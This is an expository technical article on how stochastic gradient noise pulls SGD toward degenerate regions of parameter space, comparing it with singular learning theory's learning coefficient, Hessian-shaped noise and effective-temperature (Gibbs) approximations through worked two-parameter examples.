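# How gradient noise draws stochastic gradient descent toward degenerate and invariant regions of parameter space

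## Gradient noise, degenerate points and the learning coefficient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic procedure for training neural networks. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them step by step to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets on a set of training examples. Each step uses only a small random batch of the examples, which saves computation but adds a small random error to the step.

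These random errors average to zero, yet they affect where training ends up. They can pull a network toward parameters where some neurons are dead or duplicate one another, and push it along a set of equally good solutions toward flatter ones. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes a preference that looks much the same. With plenty of data, a Bayesian learner assigns most of its probability to parameters around which the loss is unusually flat. It is hard to tell whether the two preferences are the same phenomenon without exact definitions of both.

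### The SGD step and its noise

Write θ for the parameters, ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training example i, and L(θ) for the average of the ℓᵢ over all n examples. SGD draws a batch of B examples, averages their gradients and moves θ a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets how far. The batch gradient is the full gradient ∇L plus an error ξ, so one step reads

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η [ ∇L(θ(t)) + ξ(t) ].

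The error ξ is the gradient noise. Its mean is zero because a random batch is a fair sample of the training set, and its covariance matrix Σ(θ) gives its strength in each direction. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that this covariance is roughly the covariance of a single random example's gradient divided by the batch size B. Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the typical size of the noise.

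A model with one parameter θ that always outputs θ cannot fit two examples with targets +1 and −1. With squared loss ½(θ − target)², the full gradient is θ, which is zero at θ = 0. SGD with batches of one keeps moving even from there, because the gradient on each example is −1 or +1 and the next step changes θ by η in one direction or the other. When a network's parameters fit every training example exactly, each ℓᵢ is at its minimum, so every batch gradient is zero, Σ is zero, and SGD stays where it is. All such parameters make up the zero-loss set. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls a set invariant if SGD never leaves it once inside, whatever batches it draws. A single point of the zero-loss set is the simplest invariant set.

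### Curvature and degenerate points

At a critical point θ* the full gradient vanishes, and the loss nearby is approximately

L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum. Along a direction of curvature h, a noiseless gradient step multiplies the distance from θ* by 1 − ηh. If h is zero the factor is exactly 1. To this order of approximation the full gradient does nothing in that direction, and any noise there meets no resistance. A critical point with at least one zero eigenvalue is called degenerate.

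Large networks have many such directions. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review measurements on trained networks that consistently show a few large Hessian eigenvalues and many near zero. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, also notes that the rank of the Hessian near trained parameters is generally far below the number of parameters.

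Some flat directions exist nearly everywhere in parameter space, so they do little to distinguish one solution from another. For example, in a network of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged. Other flat directions appear only at special parameters. *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians (Levine, 2026), gives the example of a weight matrix with a zero column, where the corresponding row of the preceding matrix can take any values without changing the function. Solutions therefore differ in how degenerate they are, and comparing them requires a number that measures degeneracy.

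Counting the Hessian's zero eigenvalues doesn't fully measure how degenerate a point is. For example, x⁴ and x⁶ both have zero second derivative at x = 0, but x⁶ is flatter near that point.

### The learning coefficient and its multiplicity

A better measure counts volume. Around a local minimum θ*, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. For losses that are real-analytic (equal to their power series near each point), this volume follows a law that Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives from a deep theorem in algebraic geometry. With the minimum value set to zero, it reads

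vol{L ≤ ε} ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number known in algebraic geometry as the real log canonical threshold. Its multiplicity m is a positive integer, and the constant c depends on the details of the basin. A lower λ means that the volume of good parameters shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, and that the point is more degenerate. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts Watanabe's global quantity to single points and also explains it in terms of information. Halving an already small ε requires about λ more bits to specify the parameters.

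Small cases need only school calculus.

- For L = x², the condition x² ≤ ε holds on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). So λ = 1/2 and m = 1.
- For L = x⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). So λ = 1/4 and m = 1.
- For L = x²y² on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the condition is |xy| ≤ √ε. In the positive quadrant, y can take any value when x ≤ √ε, and must stay below √ε/x when x is larger. Integrating and multiplying by four gives an area of 4√ε + 2√ε·(−log ε). The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at the origin.

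Away from the origin, a point on either axis of the last example has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, since only one of the two factors is near zero there. At the origin, where the axes cross, λ is the same but the low-loss volume gains a logarithmic factor. Between two points of equal λ, the one with larger m has more low-loss volume around it, so *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) counts it as more singular. The learning coefficient of a region is the smallest λ at any minimizer in it.

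Two rules cover these cases. When the loss is a product of even powers of separate coordinates, λ is the smallest of the reciprocals of the exponents, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. When the loss is a sum of pieces in separate coordinates, the learning coefficients of the pieces add. Near a nondegenerate minimum in d dimensions, the loss is a sum of d squares in suitable coordinates, so λ = d/2. For more complicated losses, one first has to find coordinates that turn the loss into a product, which is usually the hard part.

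### The running example

A model with two parameters is enough to show most of what matters later. Let the model be f(x,y) = xy², which one can read as a chain of three weights with two of them forced to be equal. Let the target be 0. The squared loss is

L(x,y) = ½x²y⁴.

The loss vanishes when x = 0 or y = 0, so the zero-loss set is two lines that cross at the origin. The Hessian has diagonal entries y⁴ and 6x²y² and off-diagonal entries 4xy³. Every point of the zero-loss set is degenerate, but one line is more degenerate than the other.

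| Where on the zero-loss set | Hessian eigenvalues | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line x = 0, away from the origin | y⁴ and 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Line y = 0, away from the origin | 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| The origin | 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

Near a point (0, y₀) with y₀ ≠ 0, the factor y⁴ is roughly constant and the loss behaves like x². Near (x₀, 0) with x₀ ≠ 0, it behaves like y⁴. At the origin, the product rule gives 1/4, the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) treats two-variable polynomials in general and gives the same value at the origin.

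The difference in volume is large. At a tolerance of ε = 5 × 10⁻⁹, x can move by 0.0001 in either direction from the point (0, 1) before the loss exceeds the tolerance. From (1, 0), y can move by 0.01, a hundred times as far. If the tolerance is reduced by a factor of 10,000, the ratio grows to a thousand.

### Why a Bayesian posterior favors low λ

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameters instead of picking one. It starts with a prior distribution, multiplies it by the probability of the data under each parameter, and normalizes the result to get the posterior. If L is the average negative log-probability of the n training examples, the posterior density is proportional to the prior times exp(−nL). Squared loss has the same form as L, up to a constant, when the model assumes Gaussian errors with unit variance.

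The posterior weight of a region is the integral of that density over it. Suppose the lowest loss in the region is L*. A point whose loss exceeds L* by 10/n has its density cut by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, so nearly all the weight comes from points within a few multiples of 1/n of the minimum. The weight is then about exp(−nL*) times the volume of those points. Put ε = 1/n into the volume law and that volume is of order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of the weight is the free energy of the region,

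F ≈ nL* + λ log n − (m−1) log log n,

with a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Low free energy means high posterior weight. The formula is a theorem of Watanabe's, and it requires an analytic loss and a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. Its local version, in Lau and colleagues, also requires that no minimizer nearby be more degenerate than the point in question.

Two regions with the same L* differ first in the term λ log n, so the more degenerate one gains posterior weight relative to the other as data accumulate. In the running example, with a flat prior, the posterior weight per unit length of the line y = 0 at (1, 0) exceeds that of the line x = 0 at (0, 1) by a factor of about 0.86 n^(1/4), which is 8.6 at n = 10,000 and 86 at n = 100,000,000. Both points fit perfectly, and they differ only in how much low-loss volume surrounds them.

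Degeneracy can also outweigh a small disadvantage in loss. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet describes to Filan two minima, one that looks locally like a sum of ten squares and a slightly higher one that looks like a sum of eight. Their learning coefficients are 5 and 4, so the posterior favors the higher, more degenerate minimum as long as the gap in loss is below (log n)/n, where n is the number of examples. With a gap of 0.001, it favors that minimum up to about 9,100 examples and the lower one beyond that.

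The preference also matters for prediction. Levine explains that, under the same conditions and when the model can represent the true distribution, the expected error of Bayesian predictions on new data is λ/n to leading order. Low λ therefore goes with good generalization, which is why people would like the result to carry over to SGD.

### Why none of this is yet about SGD

SGD follows one path through parameter space and at each step uses only the gradients at the current point. It computes no integral, and it cannot directly compare the low-loss volume around one solution with the volume around another far away.

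In the running example, every training example has the same target, so there is no gradient noise and SGD is plain gradient descent. With very small steps, the path obeys dx/dt = −xy⁴ and dy/dt = −2x²y³, which keeps 2x² − y² constant. A run that starts with y² > 2x² therefore ends on the line x = 0, and one that starts with y² < 2x² ends on the line y = 0. If the starting points are uniform over the square from −1 to 1, about 35 percent of runs finish on x = 0, the less degenerate line, and stay there. That share does not depend on n, whereas the posterior weight near the same line, outside a fixed neighborhood of the origin, falls toward zero like n^(−1/4). Any bias of SGD toward low λ in this example would therefore have to come from noise.

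If gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, the long-run distribution of the continuous-time approximation to SGD would be proportional to exp(−L/T) for some temperature T, as Huang and Deng explain. This distribution has the same form as a posterior, so it would also weight regions of parameter space by their volume. Real gradient noise is not uniform, since it vanishes altogether in the exact-fit case above.

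Watanabe's λ and SGD are mismatched in two further ways. First, λ is a property of the population loss, the average over all data the source could produce, whereas SGD runs on the loss of one fixed training set. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, lists the connection between them as an open problem. Second, the volume law assumes a local minimum. At a saddle point some directions lead downhill, so the volume of nearby parameters with loss no more than ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero as ε does. Levine suggests, as a candidate definition, counting only parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's on either side. SGD can spend a long time near saddles, where a comparison with λ is not well posed until the definition is settled.

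Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD training has no rigorous theoretical justification. Larsson sees little reason in advance to expect methods like SGD to prefer singular solutions, though he cites growing empirical evidence that they do. Levine's September 2026 survey still calls the relation to gradient descent "a central open question" and poses a version of it for deep linear networks as a problem for readers. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (November 2026) describes the theoretical support for the learning coefficient as limited to the Bayesian setting.

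### Three tests for a match

Many noise effects favor parameters that are flat in some sense. An effect should count as the free-energy preference, and not just a similar one, only if it passes three tests: ranking, exchange rate and coordinates.

Ranking concerns whether the effect orders points of equal loss as λ does, with ties going to larger m. If it does, then in the running example it should favor the line y = 0 over the line x = 0, and it should have no systematic preference, at leading order, between (0, 1) and (0, 2), because λ is 1/2 at both. The curvatures at these two points are 1 and 16, so an effect that responds to curvature will distinguish them. The free energy differs between them only in a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

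In the posterior, reducing the learning coefficient λ by one offsets an increase in loss of (log n)/n, so the rate at which degeneracy trades against loss depends on the number of training examples, n. The natural controls on gradient noise are the learning rate η and the batch size B. Suppose every training example is duplicated. The average loss and the distribution of batches drawn with replacement stay the same, so SGD behaves exactly as before. A posterior computed from the doubled list has 2n in place of n, so its rate changes. New examples, unlike copies, can change the loss and the noise. Still, a noise effect can match the Bayesian rate only if η, B or the noise itself depends on n in the right way.

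Coordinates are the hardest of the three for SGD. Lau and colleagues prove that λ is unchanged by any smooth, smoothly invertible change of coordinates that carries the loss along with it. Near a given point, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which can alter c but not the exponent. SGD, however, does depend on the coordinates. If we replace x in the running example by su, for some constant s, and run SGD on u and y, the gradient with respect to u is s times the gradient with respect to x, and a step in u moves x by s times as much. The change is therefore equivalent to multiplying the learning rate for x by s². The curvature across the line x = 0 goes from y⁴ to s²y⁴, while λ stays at 1/2. The strength of a noise effect will therefore nearly always depend on the coordinates, but the order in which it ranks points might not. If rescaling the weights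 can reverse that order, the effect is not a measure of λ.

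## How the strength and direction of gradient noise vary across parameter space

For squared loss, the noise covariance Σ has an exact formula in terms of the network's errors and the sensitivity of its outputs to each parameter. A few approximations reduce it to one that contains only the loss, the batch size and the Hessian.

### From residuals to curvature

Write fᵢ(θ) for the network's output on training example i, and rᵢ for the residual, which is the output minus the target. The loss on that example is ℓᵢ = ½rᵢ², and the chain rule gives its gradient:

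∇ℓᵢ = rᵢ∇fᵢ.

If SGD draws its batches with replacement, the covariance of the batch gradient is 1/B times the covariance of these vectors,

Σ = (1/B) [ avg(rᵢ²∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ) − ∇L∇Lᵀ ],

where avg denotes the average over all n examples. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, get from here to the Hessian in three steps.

1. Drop ∇L∇Lᵀ. Near a minimum, the average gradient is small compared with the gradients of single examples.
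2. Write rᵢ² as 2ℓᵢ, and replace the average of the product with the product of the averages. This is the decoupling approximation. It assumes that the loss on an example is uncorrelated with the matrix ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. The result is 2L times G, where G = avg(∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ).
3. Replace G with H. Differentiating the loss twice gives H = G + avg(rᵢ∇²fᵢ). The second term vanishes at exact fit, and near other minima it contributes little to the large eigenvalues of H.

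The outcome is

Σ ≈ (2L/B) H,

with H taken at the nearby minimum, on the assumption that G changes little within the valley around it. Mori and colleagues use the formula to estimate how fast SGD escapes from a local minimum.

According to this formula, noise fades as the fit improves and vanishes at exact fit, where the Hessian H is generally nonzero. As Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, this contradicts the assumption in many earlier analyses that Σ is a constant times H. The formula does not contain n, which is consistent with the earlier observation that duplicating every training example leaves SGD unchanged.

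The noise also vanishes along directions of zero curvature. At exact fit H equals G, so the curvature along a direction v is the average of (∇fᵢ·v)². If that average is zero, every term is zero, so no example's gradient has a component along v. This holds even if something such as label noise keeps the residuals away from zero. Directions without noise are common in large networks. All batch gradients at a given point are combinations of the same n vectors, so a network with more parameters than examples always has such directions.

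### Where decoupling fails

Consider a model with two parameters, a and b, and two training examples. The output is a on the first example and b on the second, and both targets are 0. At a = 1, b = 0, the loss is 1/4 and the Hessian is half the identity matrix. With a batch size of one, the formula gives a noise variance of 1/4 in each direction. The true variance is 1/4 along a but zero along b, because the model already fits the second example. Only examples that the model still gets wrong produce noise, so a direction can have high curvature and no noise.

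Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, say that the approximation "cannot be true in general". Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add that neither theory nor experiment supports it as a description of the whole matrix.

Mori and colleagues tested this decoupling on a small network trained to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They compared the eigenvalues of avg(ℓᵢ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ) with those of its decoupled version, L times G. The two distributions agreed at initialization and after 50 and 500 passes through the data, except for exponentially small eigenvalues. This supports the decoupling less than it seems to, because two matrices can have the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, and the exponentially small eigenvalues correspond to the nearly flat directions, which matter most for degeneracy.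 In a second test, on two larger image classifiers, the total noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training. It was not proportional early on, because the typical size of ∇fᵢ was also changing.

Weaker statements have better support. Wu and colleagues measure the ratio

μ = B tr(ΣG) / (2L tr(G²)),

which is 1 if Σ = (2L/B)G. It stayed well above zero throughout training in all four kinds of model they examined. In convolutional networks it fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. Wang and Wu leave out the ∇L∇Lᵀ term and prove, for Gaussian inputs and enough data, that the ratio stays within constant factors of 1 in linear models and certain two-layer networks, however many parameters they have. But μ gives little weight to flat directions. A direction with a hundredth of the curvature and a hundredth of the noise contributes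 a ten-thousandth as much to tr(ΣG). In the two-parameter example above, Wang and Wu's version of the ratio is exactly 1, although one of the two directions has no noise.

One class of models has an exact answer. If the output is linear in the input, though not necessarily in the parameters, and SGD sees a fresh Gaussian input each time, Wu and colleagues show that

Σ = (1/B) [ 2LG + ∇L∇Lᵀ ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is never larger than the first in any direction, so the true noise variance is between one and two times what (2L/B)G predicts. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves a similar theorem for the model it analyzes, showing that noise variance in every direction is proportional to curvature up to constants.

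### Cross-entropy

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, the negative log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Mori and colleagues give what they call a crude argument that noise is proportional to loss here too. If the network still gets M of the n examples wrong, each of these adds an amount of order one to the total loss and to the total squared gradient, so both averages scale with M/n. The argument fails once the network fits every example. In their experiments, the noise was roughly proportional to the loss L in the middle of training, and to L² once L was small.

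A calculation for a single example explains the square. If the network gives the correct class probability 1 − q, with q small, the loss is about q and its derivative with respect to the network's outputs is of order q, so the squared gradient is of order q². With squared loss, the squared gradient is instead 2ℓᵢ times the squared length of ∇fᵢ.

An older argument derives Σ ∝ H for cross-entropy from a statistical identity, which says that the covariance of the gradient equals the Hessian when a model's predicted probabilities match the true distribution of the labels. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, object that training labels are fixed, so a match would mean predicting every label with certainty, which takes infinitely large weights. They also object that doubling the loss function doubles H but quadruples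 Σ, so the factor between them must scale with the loss, as 2L/B does, and cannot be a universal constant.

### Minibatch noise, label noise and isotropic noise

Label noise keeps SGD moving at exact fit. Each time SGD uses an example, the training procedure adds a fresh random error ε, with mean zero and variance σ², to the target. At exact fit the residual is then −ε and the gradient is −ε∇fᵢ. Since ε is independent of ∇fᵢ, decoupling is exact, and

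Σ = (σ²/B) H.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) relies on this identity, with errors of +δ or −δ, so σ² = δ². The identity is the earlier formula applied to the average loss on the noisy targets, which is L + σ²/2. Twice that loss is σ² when L is zero. The noise is stronger away from the solution. For linear regression with noisy labels, Ziyin and colleagues find two further terms, which come from the parameters' fluctuation around the solution.

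A similar result holds for classifiers. *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a procedure that, with probability p, replaces the true class with a random other class. The best prediction then gives the true class a probability of 1 − p and splits the rest evenly among the other classes. These predictions match the distribution of the labels, so the statistical identity applies and Σ = H/B.

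Isotropic noise has covariance s²I at every point, for some constant s, whatever the loss or curvature. Whether noise is isotropic depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, noise that is equally strong in x and y is no longer so when x is measured in different units. In contrast, the label noise relation Σ = (σ²/B)H at exact fit holds in any coordinates, because a change of coordinates transforms Σ and H in the same way.

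The running example, with L = ½x²y⁴ and ∇f = (y², 2xy), has no minibatch noise. We can add some by changing the output to u·xy², where the input u is drawn from a standard Gaussian for each example. This leaves the average loss and the Hessian unchanged. The table gives the noise variance along x and along y at one point on each line of the zero-loss set.

| Kind of noise | At (0, 1), on the line x = 0 | At (1, 0), on the line y = 0 |
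|---|---|---|
| Minibatch | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Label | σ²/B and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Isotropic | s² and s² | s² and s² |

Label noise has different effects on the two lines. On y = 0, the more degenerate line, ∇f is zero, so errors in the target cannot move the parameters, and SGD with label noise stays at any point of the line it reaches exactly. On x = 0, label noise pushes the parameters off the line, and over many steps these pushes also cause a slow drift along it. The strength of the pushes depends on the position. With σ = 0.1, η = 0.01 and batches of one, a typical step changes x by 0.001 at (0, 1) and by 0.004 at (0, 2), although λ is the same at both points.

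Minibatch noise differs between the lines only at points near them. With batches of one, its standard deviation is about 0.14 across the line x = 0 at (0.1, 1) and about 0.0028 across the line y = 0 at (1, 0.1), which is fifty times smaller. The average gradient across the line is also fifty times smaller at the second point, so the noise is no weaker relative to the gradient. This example belongs to the class with an exact answer, and its noise variance is twice the value of (2L/B)G. H at the current point cannot replace G off the two lines. At (1, 1), for instance, H has eigenvalues of about 8.2 and −1.2, and a variance cannot be negative.

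The shape of the noise can determine what SGD learns. *Shape Matters* (2020) proves that, in a model with a known true solution, SGD with suitable label noise and learning rates recovers that solution from a large starting point. Gradient descent without noise did poorly in the experiments, and the results suggest that isotropic Gaussian noise pushes too weakly toward solutions of small norm.

### Measurements in trained networks

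Zhang and colleagues measured how noise variance depends on curvature within single layers of fully connected and convolutional image classifiers. The variance along a Hessian eigenvector was approximately a power of the curvature in that direction. For squared loss, the exponent was between 0.96 and 1.12, so the variance was nearly proportional to the curvature. For cross-entropy, it was between 1.08 and 1.51. With an exponent of 1.5, a direction with a hundredth of the curvature has a thousandth of the noise variance. The exponent also varied between layers, so no single power law fit a whole network.

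The researchers' explanation is that Σ depends on the average of the squared single-example Hessians, whereas H is the average of the Hessians themselves. Under cross-entropy, the examples with the largest curvature also align best with particular eigenvectors of H, and squaring gives these examples extra weight. When the researchers replaced each example's largest curvature with the mean of those values, the exponent for cross-entropy fell toward 1, while the results for squared loss hardly changed. The fits cover only the few hundred to 1,500 directions of highest curvature in layers of about 2,500 parameters, so they give no evidence about the flattest directions.

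Liu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers*, trained a small transformer to classify the sentiment of sentences and compared the eigenvectors of the gradient covariance with those of the Hessian in its attention layers. The subspaces of the top five eigenvectors overlapped by 0.75 to 0.90, where 1 means that they coincide, but for eigenvectors 180 to 200 the overlap was only about 0.1. Part of this drop may arise because eigenvectors are hard to tell apart when their eigenvalues are nearly equal. Still, the measurement supports alignment only for the sharpest directions.

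Other work on transformers also finds strongly uneven gradients. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) reports that the noise in 8,192 stored batch gradients from a frozen six-layer transformer was neither isotropic nor Gaussian. *Spectra* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, gradient matrices are one to two orders of magnitude larger along about 1.5 percent of directions than along the rest. This result is for the full gradient, which includes the average as well as the noise. Li and Huang (2026) show theoretically in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* that noise in the matrix of similarities between examples has a rank of at most a constant times the number of outputs, regardless of the network's width.

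Nothing pulls the parameters back along a flat direction, so it matters whether the noise there vanishes completely. Mori and colleagues conclude from their formula that SGD does not move along such directions. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) instead assume a noise variance of γ(h + ε) along a direction of curvature h, where γ is a constant and ε is small. They present this as an empirical pattern, not a general law. Under this assumption, the variance of the parameter's position levels off near ηγ/2 in a sharp direction but grows without limit in a flat one, by γη²ε at every step. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the variance in the flat direction overtakes that in the sharp one after 5,000 steps. Ignashin and colleagues observed this split in experiments on vision and language models, where the parameters stayed confined in some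 directions and kept spreading in others.

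## Effective temperature and where it fails

If gradient noise were isotropic, SGD would sample from a distribution very close to a Bayesian posterior. Its long-run distribution would be proportional to exp(−L/T), a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, where the effective temperature T measures the strength of the noise.

### The case for a temperature

At small learning rates, SGD's steps resemble a stochastic differential equation (SDE), a continuous-time equation with a drift term and a random term:

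dθ = −∇L dt + √(ηΣ) dW.

W is Brownian motion, and one unit of time t corresponds to 1/η steps. Suppose that Σ = s²I everywhere, and picture a large number of runs spread over parameter space with density p(θ). The drift carries runs downhill, which makes a flow of −p∇L. The noise carries them from crowded places to empty ones, which makes a flow of −(ηs²/2)∇p. The two flows cancel at every point if

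p ∝ exp(−L/T), with T = ηs²/2.

If the gradient of a single example has variance v in each direction, then s² = v/B and T = ηv/(2B). A posterior with a flat prior is proportional to exp(−nL), so SGD would reproduce it at T = 1/n. With 50,000 examples, batches of 128 and v = 1, this requires a learning rate of about 0.005. Other values of T give a tempered posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from this form in their attempt to connect SGD with λ.

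SGD with such noise would pass the three tests for matching the free-energy preference. By the same argument as for the posterior, with 1/T in place of n, a region with lowest loss L* has a weight of about exp(−L*/T) T^λ (log 1/T)^(m−1). Among regions of equal loss, those with smaller λ have more weight, and if λ is also equal, those with larger m do. Reducing λ by one offsets an increase in loss of T log(1/T), which equals the Bayesian rate of (log n)/n when T = 1/n. Keeping T = 1/n requires lowering η/B as the training set grows. Noise that is isotropic in other coordinates would change the weight of a bounded region by only a bounded factor, so the ranking by λ would stay the same.

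The idea dates from the late 2010s. As Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021) recount in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei chose the learning rate that brings SGD's stationary distribution as close as possible to the posterior. Smith and Le argued in 2018 that the best batch size B is proportional to the learning rate times the number of training examples n. This scaling keeps the temperature T proportional to 1/n.

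Some later work derives the Gibbs distribution for more realistic networks, though still with isotropic noise. Normalization layers make a network's output depend on the direction of the preceding weights but not their length. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva et al., 2025) shows that the direction of such weights follows exp(−L/T). If training also uses weight decay, as is common, T grows with the square root of the learning rate rather than linearly, because a higher learning rate makes the weights longer and a given step turns a long vector less than a short one.

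Even with isotropic noise, SGD follows the Gibbs distribution only in the long run. The time to cross a barrier of height ΔL grows like exp(ΔL/T). With T = 1/50,000 and a barrier of 0.01, this factor is e⁵⁰⁰, so in practice a run would never move between valleys separated by such a barrier. Within a connected low-loss region, a run can approach the Gibbs distribution much faster.

According to Lavie and colleagues, the Boltzmann distribution holds only in special cases, such as isotropic noise. Real gradient noise is not isotropic. It aligns with the Hessian and depends on the loss, and each of these properties breaks the effective-temperature argument in a different way.

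### Noise shaped like the Hessian

Take a minimum where the loss is quadratic and suppose that Σ = cH for some constant c. Label noise at exact fit has this form, with c = σ²/B. Along a direction of curvature h, the noise variance is ch, and one SGD step changes the distance x from the minimum to (1 − ηh)x − ηξ. The variance V of x settles where a step leaves it unchanged:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²ch, so V = ηc/(2 − ηh) ≈ ηc/2.

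The curvature cancels because a sharper direction pulls x back more strongly but also has proportionally larger noise variance. In directions with nonzero curvature, the stationary covariance is therefore (ηc/2) times the identity matrix. x stays where it started along any direction with zero curvature, because there is neither pull nor noise.

Under a Gibbs distribution, the variance along the same direction is T/h. With curvatures 1 and 0.01, SGD spreads equally in both directions, whereas a Gibbs distribution has 100 times the variance in the flatter one. Liu and colleagues prove the general matrix version of this result for finite learning rates. The theory broadly matched their simulations of linear regression with 1,000 examples, batches of 100 and curvatures of 1 and 0.1, though it slightly overestimated the variance. SGD departs even further from the Gibbs distribution at large learning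 rates. When ηh = 1, the variance is ηc, twice its value in a nearly flat direction, so SGD spreads more widely where the loss is sharper.

Tuning the learning rate cannot fix this. For Σ = H/B in d dimensions, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei's optimal learning rate is 2Bd/(n tr H). With two directions of curvature 1 and 0.01, this equals 3.96B/n and gives SGD a variance of 1.98/n in both directions. The posterior variance is 1/n in the sharp direction and 100/n in the flat one, so SGD's variance is about two times too large in the sharp direction and about fifty times too small in the flat one.

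The difference is clearest in the mean excess loss, the average amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum once the distribution has settled. Near a quadratic minimum it is half the sum of each curvature times the variance in its direction. For SGD with Σ = cH and a small learning rate, this gives

mean excess loss = (ηc/4) tr H.

For a Gibbs distribution in d dimensions, each direction contributes ½h · T/h = T/2, whatever its curvature. The total is dT/2, and since λ = d/2 at a nondegenerate minimum,

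mean excess loss = λT.

This second formula also holds at degenerate minima, to leading order as T goes to zero. Let Z(T) be the integral of exp(−(L − L*)/T) over a region around the minimum. By the volume law, Z(T) is proportional to T^λ up to a logarithmic factor, and the mean excess loss is T² times the derivative of log Z, which is λT. For L = x⁴, it is T/4. LLC estimators therefore sample near a trained network with added isotropic noise and divide the mean excess loss by T.

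These two formulas show the main difference between SGD noise and Bayesian sampling. The excess loss of SGD depends on how steep the loss is in each direction, while the excess loss of a Gibbs distribution depends on the number of directions and, at degenerate points, on how fast the loss rises along them.

| Curvatures at the minimum | λ | Excess loss, Gibbs | Excess loss, SGD with Σ = cH |
|---|---|---|---|
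| 1 and 0.01 | 1 | T | 0.25 ηc |
| 10 and 0.01 | 1 | T | 2.50 ηc |
| 1, and 0.01 in each of 1,001 directions | 501 | 501 T | 2.75 ηc |

Making one direction ten times steeper has nearly the same effect on SGD as adding a thousand shallow directions, but only adding directions changes λ.

In the running example, with label noise σ = 0.1, η = 0.01 and a batch size of 1, SGD has a spread of about 0.007 across the line x = 0 at both (0, 1) and (0, 2). The curvature is 1 at the first point and 16 at the second, so the mean excess loss is roughly 16 times as large at the second. Under a Gibbs distribution, the mean excess loss is T/2 at both points. Rescaling x also changes SGD's excess loss by the same factor as the curvature, but leaves λ at 1/2.

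Noise of this shape can still favor flat regions. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) analyzes two connected valleys, one flatter than the other, with noise proportional to the Hessian. A Gibbs distribution would put more than half of its weight in the flatter valley, and SGD puts even more there. The effective temperature in this model depends on the position between the valleys.

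### Noise that vanishes with the loss

The constant c is itself an idealization. For minibatch noise with squared loss, the approximation Σ ≈ (2L/B)H makes c equal to 2L/B, which changes as the parameters move. Mori and colleagues handle this by changing the clock. Near a minimum, their SDE is

dθ = −∇L dt + √(2ηLH/B) dW,

with H fixed at its value at the minimum. Let a new time τ run at speed L, so that dτ = L dt. During a short interval dτ, the drift moves the parameters by −(∇L/L) dτ, which is −∇(log L) dτ. The variance of the noise over the same interval is (2η/B)H dτ, which no longer contains L. In the new time,

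dθ = −∇(log L) dτ + √(2ηH/B) dW.

SGD thus behaves like a process with constant noise on the landscape log L. If all the relevant curvatures equal h, the noise is isotropic in those directions and has temperature ηh/B. The distribution in the new time is then L^(−B/(ηh)). To return to ordinary time, one divides by L, because the process spends more ordinary time where the new clock runs slowly. The result is

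p ∝ L^(−φ), with φ = 1 + B/(ηh).

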